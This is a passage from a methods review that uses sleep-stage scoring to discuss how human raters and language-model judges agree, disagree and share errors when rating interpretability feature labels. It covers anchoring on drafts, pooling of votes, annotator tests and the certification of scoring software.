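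The clearest sign of a draft's influence in the Dutch study is the change in another measure, the number of times per hour that the sleeper's blood oxygen drops. When the technicians worked with a draft instead of by themselves, the ICC for this number rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but the median also nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.0. The program may have caught real drops that people overlook, or the technicians may have left false ones in place, and agreement would rise in either case.

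To tell whether drafts help scorers or anchor them, researchers could plant errors in the drafts and count how many the scorers correct. They could also give two groups drafts from different programs. If the drafts only help people apply the rules, the groups should score similarly, but if people are anchoring, each group's scores will stay close to its own draft.

These experiments matter for ordinary practice because AASM standards require a qualified person to check and edit any computer scoring before a specialist interprets it. The standards also keep scorers from seeing one another's answers in the quarterly comparison, but that rule doesn't mention computer drafts. A technologist and a director who both start from the same program's output could agree on nearly everything without making independent judgements.

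The risk is at least as great with feature labels, because a person checking one usually starts by reading what a language model wrote. It would be better to show the rater measurements first, such as the words on which the feature is most active, its activity in weaker windows, and similar windows where it is inactive. The rater should write down a label before seeing the model's, and the researchers should keep both. Measurements can also mislead all raters in the same way, for example when every window comes from the top of the activity range, but the rater still has to draw the conclusion.

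If raters have to work from drafts to save time, the researchers can vary the drafts. For the giving-back feature, half of the raters might start from "refunds of money" and the other half from "returning property", and both halves would see the same windows. If most of the first group still write about money at the end, their agreement comes from the draft. Including a few drafts that belong to other features would show whether the raters are checking the windows at all.

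## Ways of combining raters who disagree

Independent raters will disagree on some items however good their instructions are, but most analyses need one answer per item. Researchers can get that answer by taking a vote, asking another rater, having the raters discuss the item, or calculating it from the ratings. They can also change the analysis so that it uses all the answers. The choice of method matters little on clear items but can determine the result on ambiguous ones.

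Anderer and colleagues show an epoch from the 76-year-old patient whose sleep twelve experts staged. Seven chose N2, four chose N1 and one chose wake. The table shows how each method would combine these answers.

| Method | Result for this epoch |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | N2 |
| Weighted vote | N2, unless the four who chose N1 have much higher weights |
| Two scorers, and a third to settle disputes | N2 (68% of the time), N1 (28%) or wake (4%), if the three are a random choice from the twelve |
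| Discussion to consensus | One stage that everybody accepts, probably N2 or N1 |
| Statistical pooling | N2, with a probability above 0.999 |
| Keeping the distribution | N2 0.58, N1 0.33, wake 0.08 |

The figure for pooling assumes that each expert is right 85% of the time, that wrong answers are spread evenly across the other four stages, and that the experts err independently. Under those assumptions, seven votes for N2 against four for N1 are overwhelming evidence for N2, even though a third of the experts chose N1.

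### Votes, weights and a third rater

Majority voting is good at removing careless mistakes. If three raters each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 13% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 5% of the time. But the vote also produces a definite answer when an item is ambiguous, and readers who see only the result can't tell which items were ambiguous.

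Votes can also end in a tie, as they did on 3.6% of the epochs that ten scorers staged for Nikkonen and colleagues. In *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) broke ties by giving more weight to scorers who agreed better with the rest of the panel. This makes sense if the scorers who agree less are careless, but it also rewards conformity. In one of their datasets, the two scorers who agreed best with each other had a kappa of 0.78, yet one of them had the second-lowest agreement with the consensus. In a panel of three or four, such a pair would raise each other's weights, and any habit they shared would count for more. Basing the weights on items with undisputed answers would be safer.

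Asking a third rater only when the first two disagree takes fewer ratings than asking all three every time, and for yes-or-no questions it gives the same result as a majority of three. With error rates of 13%, the first two raters disagree on 23% of items, so 100 items need about 223 ratings instead of 300. But if one senior person settles every dispute, nearly all the ambiguous cases will reflect that person's habits. The third rater should also judge the item without seeing the first two answers, so that the third rating is independent.

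When there are more than two categories, the third rater may disagree with both of the others. *Validation of a Neurophysiological-Based Wearable Device (Somfit) for the Assessment of Sleep* used three raters and recorded an epoch as "discordant" if they chose three different stages. Recording the disagreement is more honest than picking one of the three stages, but this rule misses most ambiguous epochs. An epoch on the boundary between N1 and N2 has only two plausible stages, so three raters will nearly always produce a majority. Three raters who answer yes or no always produce a majority, so the rule would never flag their disagreements.

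### Discussing until everybody agrees

Unlike voting, discussion can change raters' minds. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists stage 1,920 epochs independently. The technologists disagreed on 29% and then met to discuss 30 of the disputed epochs. They had no time limit and could declare an epoch irresolvable, but they reached unanimous agreement on all 30.

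The outcome of the discussion often differed from the majority vote (the kappa between them was only 0.54). The kappa between a technologist's original answers and the outcome was 0.63 for one technologist, 0.50 for another and 0.02 for the third. Over the whole dataset, all three pairs of technologists had similar kappas (0.68 to 0.71), so the third was not an unusual scorer. This technologist may have been wrong about the disputed epochs, or may have given way more easily. Although the final answers were unanimous, we can't tell which without an independent answer to compare them against.

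The better reason to hold discussions is that they reveal why raters disagree. One of the two most common causes was that an epoch contained several stages and the technologists differed over which one took up most of it. The other was that they had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same wave looked larger to one than to another. A laboratory can quickly fix the scales, but voting would not have revealed the problem. Three of the disputes were resolved once the technologists agreed on an earlier epoch. Raters of feature labels could have similar misunderstandings, for example if one judges only the marked words and another judges the whole window.

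In *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) tried a written form of adjudication with 18 technologists in panels of three. Panel members took turns reconsidering the disputed epochs, each seeing the others' latest answers and the reasons given in earlier rounds. Three panels wrote their reasons freely. The other three had to cite a rule from a list of 36 and state whether each of its conditions was met, with "no", "unlikely", "likely" or "yes". Agreement rose from about 66% to 83% with free writing and from 63% to 86% with cited rules. The panels that cited rules scored recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease and the others scored recordings of healthy sleepers, so the comparison doesn't show which form works better.

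In the written procedure, about one epoch in six or seven remained in dispute, whereas the face-to-face group settled every disagreement. Disagreements also persisted in a larger study by the same researchers, which, according to the University of Waterloo, covered 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases. Some remaining disagreement seems better than complete agreement, because disputes that persist after raters exchange reasons are good candidates for equivocal cases.

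In the pilot, each recording had a single panel, so nobody knows whether a second panel would have reached the same answers. De Chazal and colleagues point out that sleep medicine assumes panels are more consistent than single scorers but has not yet tested this. Until it does, researchers who use discussion should keep the original independent answers and calculate agreement from those.

### Choosing the items and pooling the answers

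Statistical pooling accounts for how often raters make mistakes and how common each answer is. Oikarinen and colleagues used it in a crowdsourcing study that aimed to measure the correlation between a neuron's activity and the presence of the labelled concept over 50,000 images. Online workers judged whether each image they saw showed the concept, and they were wrong about 13% of the time. At $0.004 per judgement, having three workers judge every image would have cost about $600 per label.

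Most of the saving came from the choice of images. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 will contain none of them nine times out of ten. The program therefore used *importance sampling*, favouring images that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimated to contain the concept. It then weighted each chosen image to correct for its higher chance of selection. This method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the judgements.

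The weights are essential because a sample with too many strong activations favours overly broad labels. Researchers who label text features could use the same method, since they already know the feature's activity in every window. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling by activity alone, without SigLIP, also saved a good deal.

To combine the workers' answers, they applied Bayes' rule. It starts from a *prior*, the probability that the concept is present before anybody votes. If every worker has a 13% error rate, the rule amounts to

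odds after voting = prior odds × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes votes − no votes)

so each extra yes multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The table gives the resulting probability for three workers, first with a prior of 1%, which the study applied to every concept and image in one version of its analysis, and then with a prior of 50%.

| Votes | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 0.75 | 0.997 |
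| Two yes, one no | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| One yes, two no | 0.002 | 0.13 |

With the 1% prior, the concept is very unlikely to be present even when two of the three raters vote yes. If ten of 1,000 images show lizards, then on average three of those ten and 44 of the other 990 will get exactly two yes votes. This means that only 3 of the 47 images with exactly two yes votes show a lizard.

The right prior depends on how the researcher chose the items. In a detection test where half the windows are active, a prior of 1% would wrongly overturn most majority votes. The crowdsourcing study may have had this problem too, because importance sampling picks images likely to show the concept. That could explain why pooling with the 1% prior did only about as well as a majority vote.

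The further fivefold saving reported in the study came from changing the prior to SigLIP's own estimate for each image. Most of the improvement is therefore due to adding another rater, a model, rather than to the formula. The model can outweigh two workers who agree. Its estimates were allowed to range from 0.001 to 0.999, and two workers who both say yes can raise an estimate of 0.001 only to 0.04.

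With both savings, two workers per image and 90 images per label were enough, which cost $0.72 per label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 1,000 labels for $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the savings. They expected the correlations to have an error of about 12% when using SigLIP's prior and 16% when using the 1% prior. Those estimates come from five neurons with unambiguous concepts, so the error would probably be larger for vaguer labels.

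The labels that scored best came from a method that two of the researchers had developed and that also uses SigLIP. The method ranked first with both priors, so SigLIP's votes didn't change which method ranked first, but they widened its lead over the second-best method, from 0.028 to 0.052 for one of the two image models. Anyone who uses a language model both to write labels and to supply the prior should make the same comparison.

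### When raters make the same mistakes

The pooling formula assumes that all workers are equally accurate, that they are as likely to err on one image as on another, and that one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that relaxes the first assumption. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater mistakes each category for each of the others. It then uses these error rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. A scorer who often records N2 as N3 therefore has less influence when they record N3.

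The Dawid and Skene model still assumes that raters err independently once the true category is fixed. Equivocal items violate this assumption, because an epoch that confuses one scorer tends to confuse the others. Some later models, such as the 2009 model by Jacob Whitehill and colleagues, also estimate how difficult each item is. They handle hard items better, but they too assume that every item has one true answer. A probability of 0.5 in these models means that the answer is unknown, not that both answers are acceptable.

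Shared mistakes are a particular problem with language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges that chose the better of two texts. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206, and the design effect gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Changing the model family or the wording of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. If the judges had the workers' 13% error rate and the prior were 1%, ten yes votes from independent judges would make a yes answer practically certain. If the shared errors make those ten votes equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, the probability of yes is roughly 0.89.

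*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. On questions about language inference, the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Adding judges beyond five had almost no benefit, and no weighting scheme made up for the shared errors. Neither paper tested feature labels, so the figures could differ there, but there is no obvious reason to expect judges to be more independent when they read a vague label.

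### Keeping the whole distribution

Researchers can show the disagreement instead of choosing one answer. For a night that several people have staged, a *hypnodensity* chart shows the share of scorers who chose each stage in every epoch. The epoch at the start of this section would appear as 58% N2, 33% N1 and 8% wake.

A hypnodensity chart also gives different totals from a majority vote. For the 76-year-old patient, the majority vote gave 62 minutes of N1, while the chart gave 78.3 minutes, the same as the average of the twelve experts' totals. An epoch with four votes out of twelve for N1 adds ten seconds to the N1 total in the chart but nothing in the majority vote. Because N1 often comes second, majority voting tends to undercount it. Averaging doesn't systematically undercount the less popular stage, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since it includes every expert's habits.

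Bakker and colleagues make the strongest case for these charts. They combined three datasets totaling 95 nights and counted the epochs on which every scorer agreed.

| Nights | Scorers per night | Unanimous epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 46% |
| 15 | 9 | 38% |
| 10 | 12 | 32% |

Within each dataset, they also calculated the figure for every smaller group of scorers. The average decline closely followed the curve

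unanimous share = 98% × (number of scorers)^(−0.44)

which gives about 72% for two scorers and falls below 25% at 24. They conclude that ambiguity is "the rule rather than the exception" and that charts of probabilities should replace single stages.

Unanimity falls as a panel grows even if every epoch is perfectly clear, because a larger panel has more chances to make a slip. The decline alone is therefore no evidence of ambiguity. To test whether plain error could explain it, suppose that all epochs are equally hard and that two scorers agree only when both are right. Each must then be right about 85% of the time to give 72% agreement between pairs, and twelve scorers would all be right on

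0.85¹² ≈ 14%

of epochs. If wrong answers sometimes coincide, the prediction is slightly lower. The observed share was 32%, so errors can't be spread evenly over the epochs. Some epochs must be much easier than others, with the disagreements concentrated on the hard ones. The differences between stages point the same way. According to the fitted curves, unanimity falls below 50% with only two scorers for N1, but not until about 16 for wake and REM.

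This result supports the idea that some epochs are truly ambiguous, but not that most are. The study counts an epoch as ambiguous if even one of twelve scorers dissents. If 90% of all technologists would call an epoch N2, a panel of twelve would fail to be unanimous 72% of the time, yet few people would call that epoch ambiguous. A count of epochs on which a second stage got at least a quarter of the votes would be more informative.

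The curve doesn't apply to every panel either. It predicts 36% unanimity for ten scorers, but the ten scorers in the Sleep Revolution study reached 48%. The extrapolation to 24 scorers is even less certain.

Six of the nine authors worked for Philips, whose scoring program the paper evaluates. The program estimates the probability of each stage without a panel, so the company benefits if doctors see assigning a single stage to each epoch as misleading. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but the counts of unanimous epochs are simple enough that the company's interest hardly affects them.

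A hypnodensity chart also doesn't show whether scorers disagree because an epoch is ambiguous or because their scoring habits differ. In one stretch of sleep described by Bakker and colleagues, six of the twelve scorers saw mostly N3, four saw mostly N2, and two saw a mixture. The chart shows N3 at 0.6 and N2 at 0.4. Most scorers were consistent throughout the stretch, so the split looks more like two interpretations of the rules than uncertainty about each epoch. Researchers who publish distributions should therefore also publish each rater's answers.

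Researchers can do the equivalent for feature labels by recording the share of judges who say that each window fits the label. A window about store credit might get 0.5 for "refunds of money". The researchers can then correlate these shares directly with the feature's activity. Oikarinen and colleagues did something similar when they used the pooled probabilities in the correlation without rounding them to yes or no.

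### Accepting more than one answer

Another option is to accept several answers as correct. Sleep researchers tested this in 2023 on 70 nights that six technologists had staged. They accepted any stage that at least two technologists had chosen for an epoch, reasoning that two people would rarely make the same error by chance. When they checked each technologist against the other five, agreement averaged 80.8% under majority rule and 96.1% under the new rule.

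The new rule marked the same answers more leniently, so nobody's scoring had improved. But it is fairer to a technologist who chooses a reasonable minority stage, and the 4% of answers still marked wrong are more likely to be real mistakes. Its weakness is the assumption about chance, because two technologists from one centre may well share a wrong habit, which the rule would then accept.

A feature can also have several acceptable labels. "Returning something to its owner" and "giving back what one received" might both describe the giving-back feature well. In such cases, votes should only nominate candidates. If two explainers out of ten write "refunds of money", a two-vote rule would accept that label, but windows about returned paintings and umbrellas would show that it is too narrow. A researcher can test every candidate on the same new windows and publish all those that do about as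 well as the best one. The sets of labels that Yan and colleagues produce by resampling would supply good candidates.

When judges sort windows, an "equivocal" category can serve the same purpose. It is probably better to assign it from independent answers than to offer it to a panel, since the technologists who could declare an epoch irresolvable never did. For instance, a window could count as equivocal if 30% to 70% of the answers are yes.

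The equivocal category has to affect the label's score, or vague labels will have an advantage. Suppose a label has 20 test windows, of which four are equivocal, and predicts 15 of the other 16 correctly. It scores 94% if the equivocal windows are left out and 85% if they count as half right. A vaguer label might have ten equivocal windows and get the other ten right, which would score 100% by the first method and 75% by the second. The researcher should report the share of equivocal windows beside the score, because a label that leaves judges undecided about half the windows isn't much use for predicting what a feature does.

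### Confidence ratings and the number of raters

Raters can also report how confident they are. The best evidence on this comes from sleep spindle scoring. Lacourse, Yetton and colleagues (2020), in *Massive online data annotation, crowdsourcing to generate high quality sleep spindle annotations*, asked people to mark spindles in recordings from 180 sleepers and to rate their confidence. The researchers counted a mark as 1 for high confidence, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for low, and counted no mark as 0. They averaged these values over the experts and kept the spindles whose average passed a threshold.

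The best threshold was 0.2 for younger sleepers and 0.35 for older ones, well below a majority. With five experts, a single confident mark gives an average of 0.2. A low threshold makes sense when people overlook real spindles more often than they mark false ones. Judges who check a label against long windows may also miss brief mentions, so a simple majority could miss them too. Researchers can set the threshold on features with undisputed labels, then keep it fixed for the rest.

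Wendt and colleagues, in *Inter-expert and intra-expert reliability in sleep spindle scoring* (2015), also found that confidence ratings were more reliable than yes-or-no answers. They had 24 experts mark spindles and measured a kappa of 0.52 between experts and 0.66 between two attempts by the same expert. So most of the disagreement would have remained even if all the experts had had the same habits. They estimate that a dataset needs two or three experts for "substantial" reliability and at least four for "almost perfect" reliability. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the kappa of 0.52 supports the same numbers of experts, giving 0.68 for two, 0.76 for three and 0.81 for four.

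Untrained raters can replace experts if there are more of them. Lacourse and colleagues found that adding raters beyond two to four experts or three to ten non-experts brought little improvement. *Sleep spindle detection based on non-experts* recommends at least six non-experts for N2 sleep and nine for N3 sleep, where slow waves make spindles harder to see.

These numbers are for producing one good set of answers. Measuring how ambiguous a particular item is takes many more raters. If four experts out of twelve choose N1, the share of all experts who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. A sensible plan on a limited budget would be to have two or three raters judge every window, then add more raters for the windows on which they disagree and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how often the first raters agreed by luck.

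## Automated raters compared with human panels

Language models judge most feature labels because people would cost too much, and sleep laboratories use scoring programs for the same reason. A program can reasonably replace a person if it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with one another, but this comparison is easy to get wrong.

### The choice of reference

Suppose that three people and a program answer the same yes-or-no questions, and that yes and no are equally common. The program is as accurate as each person, since all four are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

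| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 75% | 0.49 |
| Program with one person | 75% | 0.49 |
| Program with the majority of the three people | 81% | 0.61 |
| One person with the majority, own vote included | 87% | 0.75 |

A researcher who compared the program's 81% with the 75% between two people would wrongly conclude that the program outperforms them, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. Comparing it with the 87%, which includes each person's own vote, would make the program look worse than the people.

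In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) asked OpenAI's model o3 whether captions fitted images, which is much like asking a judge whether a window fits a label. Three people answered the same questions for about 4,000 pairs. The kappa between o3 and their majority was 0.65, within the range for pairs of those people (0.64 to 0.68). Against each person separately, o3 reached only 0.57 to 0.61. The comparison with the majority therefore hid that o3 agreed with each person slightly less than the people agreed with each other.

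One fair method is to measure the program's agreement with each person separately and compare it with the agreement between pairs of people. Another is to leave out one person at a time, combine the others' answers, and compare both the program and the omitted person with the result, so that both are judged against the same reference and neither has contributed to it. This second method works better with larger panels, because in a panel of three the remaining two people will often disagree.

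A single person is a poor reference, because nobody can tell from a disagreement whether the program or the person is wrong. Kappa with one person can also stay the same when the program's behaviour changes. o3 had a kappa of 0.66 with one expert on each of two sets of images, but it rejected 20% of the pairs that the expert accepted in the first set and 35% in the second. A judge that does well on labels about grammar may likewise be too strict on labels about topics.

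The skill and care of the human raters also matter. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), students and a trained linguist classified evaluative language in TED talks. The students often disagreed with each other, while the language models agreed most closely with the linguist. A test that only requires a model to agree with people as well as they agree with each other is easy to pass if the panel is careless.

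### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the method of leaving out one person into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model annotate the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
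3. Whichever of the two has the higher share gets a point for that item. In a tie, both get one.
4. The researcher averages the points over all items and tests whether the model's average is higher than the person's average minus a margin ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for making several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

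For example, suppose that raters A and B and the model all label a window about store credit as fitting "refunds of money", but rater C labels it as not fitting. If we set C aside, A and B both agree with the model and not with C, so the model gets the point. If we set A aside, B agrees with both A and the model while C agrees with neither, so A and the model each get a point.

The margin exists because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. A margin of 0.2 is too generous for rare labels. Suppose that 10 of 100 windows fit a label and three experts agree on all 100. A judge that rejects every window does worse than each expert on those ten and equally well on the other 90. Its average is 0.9 and each expert's is 1. The gap is well within the margin, so the judge passes without recognising a single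 example. Researchers should therefore test a judge of feature labels on a balanced set of windows, or separately on the windows that people say fit.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets and found that they could replace people in some cases but not others. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people annotate every item. Its program repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed number of human answers for each, and replaces one with the model's answer. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than in all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. This version is more practical for features because a study with many features will probably divide them among many people.

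Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model will do well if it repeats a mistake most people make and may fail if it avoids the mistake.

### Sleep-scoring programs

Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues (*CAISR*, 2025) used recordings from more than 25,000 people to develop CAISR, a program that marks sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and limb movements. They tested it on three datasets in which several technicians had scored each night. They report that, for sleep stages, the program agreed with the technicians at least as well as the technicians agreed with one another.

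The result is less convincing for one dataset, from a Boston hospital. The program at first did worse than the technicians there. Nasiri and colleagues then adjusted it on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half. All three technicians worked in the same laboratory, so the adjustment may have fitted the program to that laboratory's habits.

Their standard for equivalence is also lenient. They count the program as equivalent to the technicians if the 95% intervals around the two agreement figures overlap, which is more likely in a small study because its intervals are wider. With intervals of ±0.1, a program with a kappa of 0.65 would count as equivalent to technicians with a kappa of 0.80. A *non-inferiority test* avoids this problem because the researcher decides in advance how much worse the program may be, and the data must rule out a larger difference.

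The researcher should also choose the measure in advance. In *Longitudinal, EEG-based assessment of sleep in people with epilepsy*, a program that scored the sleep of healthy people passed a non-inferiority test on F1 (p = 0.016) but failed the same test on kappa (p = 0.074).

For limb movements, Nasiri and colleagues had members of their team recheck the Boston recordings in several rounds. The three technicians' results agreed closely with one another (0.87) but poorly with the rechecked labels (a median of 0.41), while CAISR's agreement with the rechecked labels was 0.89. Nasiri and colleagues conclude that the technicians shared systematic errors, and they may well be right. But the people who rechecked the labels also helped develop CAISR, so they may have interpreted the rules the same way its programmers did.

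CAISR scored much lower on limb movements against an outside reference. When Tripathi and colleagues ran it on the recordings from AASM's training programme, its kappa with the expert panel was 0.11. It agreed with the panel on 94.9% of epochs, but a program that never marked a movement would have agreed on 96.3%. The two studies used different recordings and counted movements differently, and one of the human technicians did hardly better than CAISR, with a kappa of 0.12. Still, the high score against the team's own labels doesn't carry over to every reference.

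CAISR did much better on sleep stages. It agreed with the panel on 82.1% of epochs, almost exactly the average for the three technicians in the study, with a kappa of 0.70. Tripathi and colleagues also point out that it fell short of the 0.88 between the panel and the users' most common answer, but the 0.88 compares two combined judgements, so it doesn't show that the program is worse than a person. It would be more useful to compare CAISR with how well one panel member agrees with the rest of the panel, but members' individual scores were not available.

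Comparing a program with the range of human results can also mislead. *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* used 50 nights, each scored ten times, apparently from the Sleep Revolution project. The program matched the majority on 83% of epochs, and individual scorers matched the majority on 69% to 91%. A program that matched on only 70% would also have been within that range. The scorers' average of 86% is a more demanding standard.

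In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, a model had a kappa of 0.864 with the consensus on 27 recordings, while four scorers had kappas of 0.859 to 0.880. If the consensus included the scorers' own votes, which would raise their kappas, the model may be at least as good as they are.

### Recordings chosen because the program did badly

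Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, tested a program on people whose sleep is especially hard to score. Parkinson's disease can weaken or remove signs such as sleep spindles. A second person scored 31 of the nights again without seeing the program's results or the first scorer's.

| Pair | All 31 nights | Nights with low initial agreement |
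|---|---|---|
| First scorer and program | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Second scorer and program | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| First and second scorer | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Strøm and colleagues conclude that the program agreed with each scorer at least as well as the scorers agreed with each other. They chose 21 of the 31 nights because the first scorer and the program had a kappa below 0.6 on them, so the kappa of 0.54 between scorers is probably lower than it would be on typical nights.

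This selection also lowers the measured agreement between the first scorer and the program, because some of their disagreement on those nights was due to chance and wouldn't recur with a new scorer. However, the program was trained partly on other nights from the same research centres, which may have brought it closer to the first scorer's habits. The second scorer is a fairer reference because the researchers didn't use that person's answers to choose the nights. The program had a kappa of 0.58 with the second scorer and the first scorer had 0.54, which is too small a difference on 31 nights to show that the program is better.

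On the epochs where the two scorers agreed, the program's kappa rose to 0.74. Leaving out disputed epochs removes many of the hard cases, so this figure doesn't show how the program would do on a whole night.

### How AASM certifies scoring software

Companies need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell scoring software in the United States. According to AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program*, the FDA mainly checks whether a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and companies tend to submit their own performance data. AASM's executive director, Steve Van Hout, told Arnett of *Sleep Review* magazine that companies' tests varied widely and that nobody had clearly defined acceptable performance.

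The academy therefore started a pilot programme in 2023, limited to sleep stages. Nine technologists and two physicians scored more than 100 recordings from various institutions. The academy planned to run each company's software on these unpublished recordings, using an academy computer, and compare the answers with the panel's. To pass, software had to be at least as accurate as human scorers.

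That criterion is hard to evaluate from outside because the academy's public descriptions give no numerical threshold, and AASM's *Autoscoring Certification* page offered the pilot's standards only on request. The same program can also look better or worse than a person depending on whether the academy compares it with individual scorers or with their consensus.

Three products passed the pilot. The first was Philips's Somnolyzer, which Bakker and colleagues evaluated. Sleep Review reported that SOMNOmedics' DOMINO 3.0 had joined it and EnsoData's software. In 2026 the academy extended certification to arousals, breathing events and leg movements, using more than 140 recordings and a panel of 14 technologists. AASM's *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program* describes the standard as accuracy comparable to manual scoring by trained professionals. The only product on the new list is EnsoSleep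 8.3, which is certified for all four tasks from October 2026 to October 2029.

Penzel and Salanitro (2025) write in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* that certified software now performs as well as visual scoring. The studies of CAISR and the Parkinson's program make this plausible for sleep stages, but they also show that a program can do well on stages and badly on another task. The academy is therefore sensible to certify each task separately. Testing on unpublished recordings is also good practice, because companies can't adjust their software to fit them. Interpretability researchers could do the same by keeping a set of human judgements private and running new automated judges on it themselves.

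### Model judges of feature labels

Researchers can check an automated judge's predictions against a feature's recorded activity, but they need people to find out whether the judge uses labels as a human would. If the judge correctly predicts activity from a label that people misunderstand, the label's score will overstate how useful the label is to them.

In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read the same active windows as the model explainer for each of 30 features, wrote a label, and then judged 15 new windows. Their predictions matched those of the model judge, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time. But the correlation between each annotator's scores for the 30 features and the judge's averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

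The 97.3% match and the correlation of 0.74 can both be right, because the scores differed little from feature to feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions, so a 97.3% match means about 12 differences, or fewer than one for every two features. One difference changes a feature's score by 1/15, or about 0.07. If the 12 differences fell on 12 different features, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.06. This is smaller than the change from one difference, so a few differences are enough to change the ranking of the features.

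In the example that Jin and colleagues print, six of the 15 windows fit the label, which describes words for round things. If that share is typical, chance agreement is about 52% and kappa is about 0.94, so the high match isn't just a result of nearly all windows being inactive.

The people and the judge seem to have made the same mistakes, which is more worrying. The judge's average score for the two SAEs in this comparison was about 0.92, so if the 30 features were typical, it was wrong on about 35 of the 450 windows. An annotator who disagreed with the judge on only 12 windows must have made the same mistake on at least 23 of those 35. If their errors had been independent, the two would have shared about three mistakes.

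The likely reason is that the annotators and the explainer had seen the same active windows, which may have led them to the same overly narrow labels. So the study is good evidence that the automated procedure gives similar results to these annotators, but not that the labels are right. It also doesn't test the judge alone, because the annotators used their own labels and the judge used the explainer's.

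Without a figure for agreement between the annotators, we can't say whether the judge did as well as another person would have. A fuller study would have two or more people and the judge rate the same labels, much as Liu and colleagues had two researchers rate the same explanations.

### Errors that models share

Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5 as the judge. Across SAE types, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.94 with those of GPT-5-mini, which shows that the results don't depend on errors specific to the smaller model. But both models come from OpenAI and may misread the same labels, so a model from another company would have been a better check.

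Models from different companies can disagree considerably. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven models annotate descriptions of rituals. On six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching together, the average kappa was 0.57 between two people but 0.23 between models.

Part of this gap comes from the smallest model, which has three billion parameters and output "yes" for nearly everything. Its kappa with any other model must therefore have been close to 0. It was in six of the 21 pairs, and without them the average would be about 0.32. Stronger models are now available, so the exact figure matters less than measuring agreement for the judges and labels being used.

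Low agreement between judges doesn't rule out shared errors. Two judges can disagree on weak examples because they use different thresholds, and still both misjudge an unusual one. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much. When Goodall and colleagues took the most common of ten answers from one model, F1 typically rose by only 0.01 to 0.02.

A feature's recorded activity can help researchers find errors that raters share. If two people and two models from different companies apply the same label to the same windows, the pattern of their answers suggests where a mistake comes from.

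| Feature | People | Models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | The label is too narrow |
| Inactive | Fits | Fits | The label is too broad |
| Active | Fits | Doesn't fit | The models share a misreading |
| Active | Doesn't fit | Fits | The models read more into the label than people do |
| Either | Split | Split | The window is equivocal |

Because the activity itself can be noisy, a pattern that recurs over many windows is much stronger evidence than a single window. The fourth row is easy to overlook because it raises the label score. For example, two models might both accept windows about returned paintings for the label "refunds of money". Their predictions would be right for the giving-back feature, but a person who relied on the label would get those windows wrong.

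### Models that judge their own labels

The risk of a shared misreading is greatest when the same model writes and judges the labels, as Gemini Flash did for van der Ben and colleagues. The model may interpret a vague phrase in the same idiosyncratic way both times. A detection test limits the effect of this, because the judge still has to predict activity correctly. A judge that only rates how plausible a label sounds doesn't face this check, and may give a label a high rating just because it matches the model's own style.

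Researchers can measure this effect by having two models each write labels for the same features, then each judge all the labels on the same windows. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Judged by model A | Judged by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from model A | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Labels from model B | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The average is 0.845 when a model judges its own labels and 0.765 when it judges the other's, an advantage of 0.08. This calculation cancels out any general difference between the two explainers or between the two judges. A researcher who used only model A as the judge would think model A's labels were clearly better, and one who used only model B would think the opposite. Testing both sets of labels with a group of people could show which are more useful to human readers.

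### Silent changes of version

A validated judge can stop being valid if its provider changes the model but keeps the name. Goodall and colleagues cite large evaluations in which models' annotations varied enough between runs, between models and over time to change the conclusions of later analyses. AASM's pilot certificates named the software version for a similar reason, and EnsoSleep went from version 6.26.0 in the pilot to 8.3 in the full programme.

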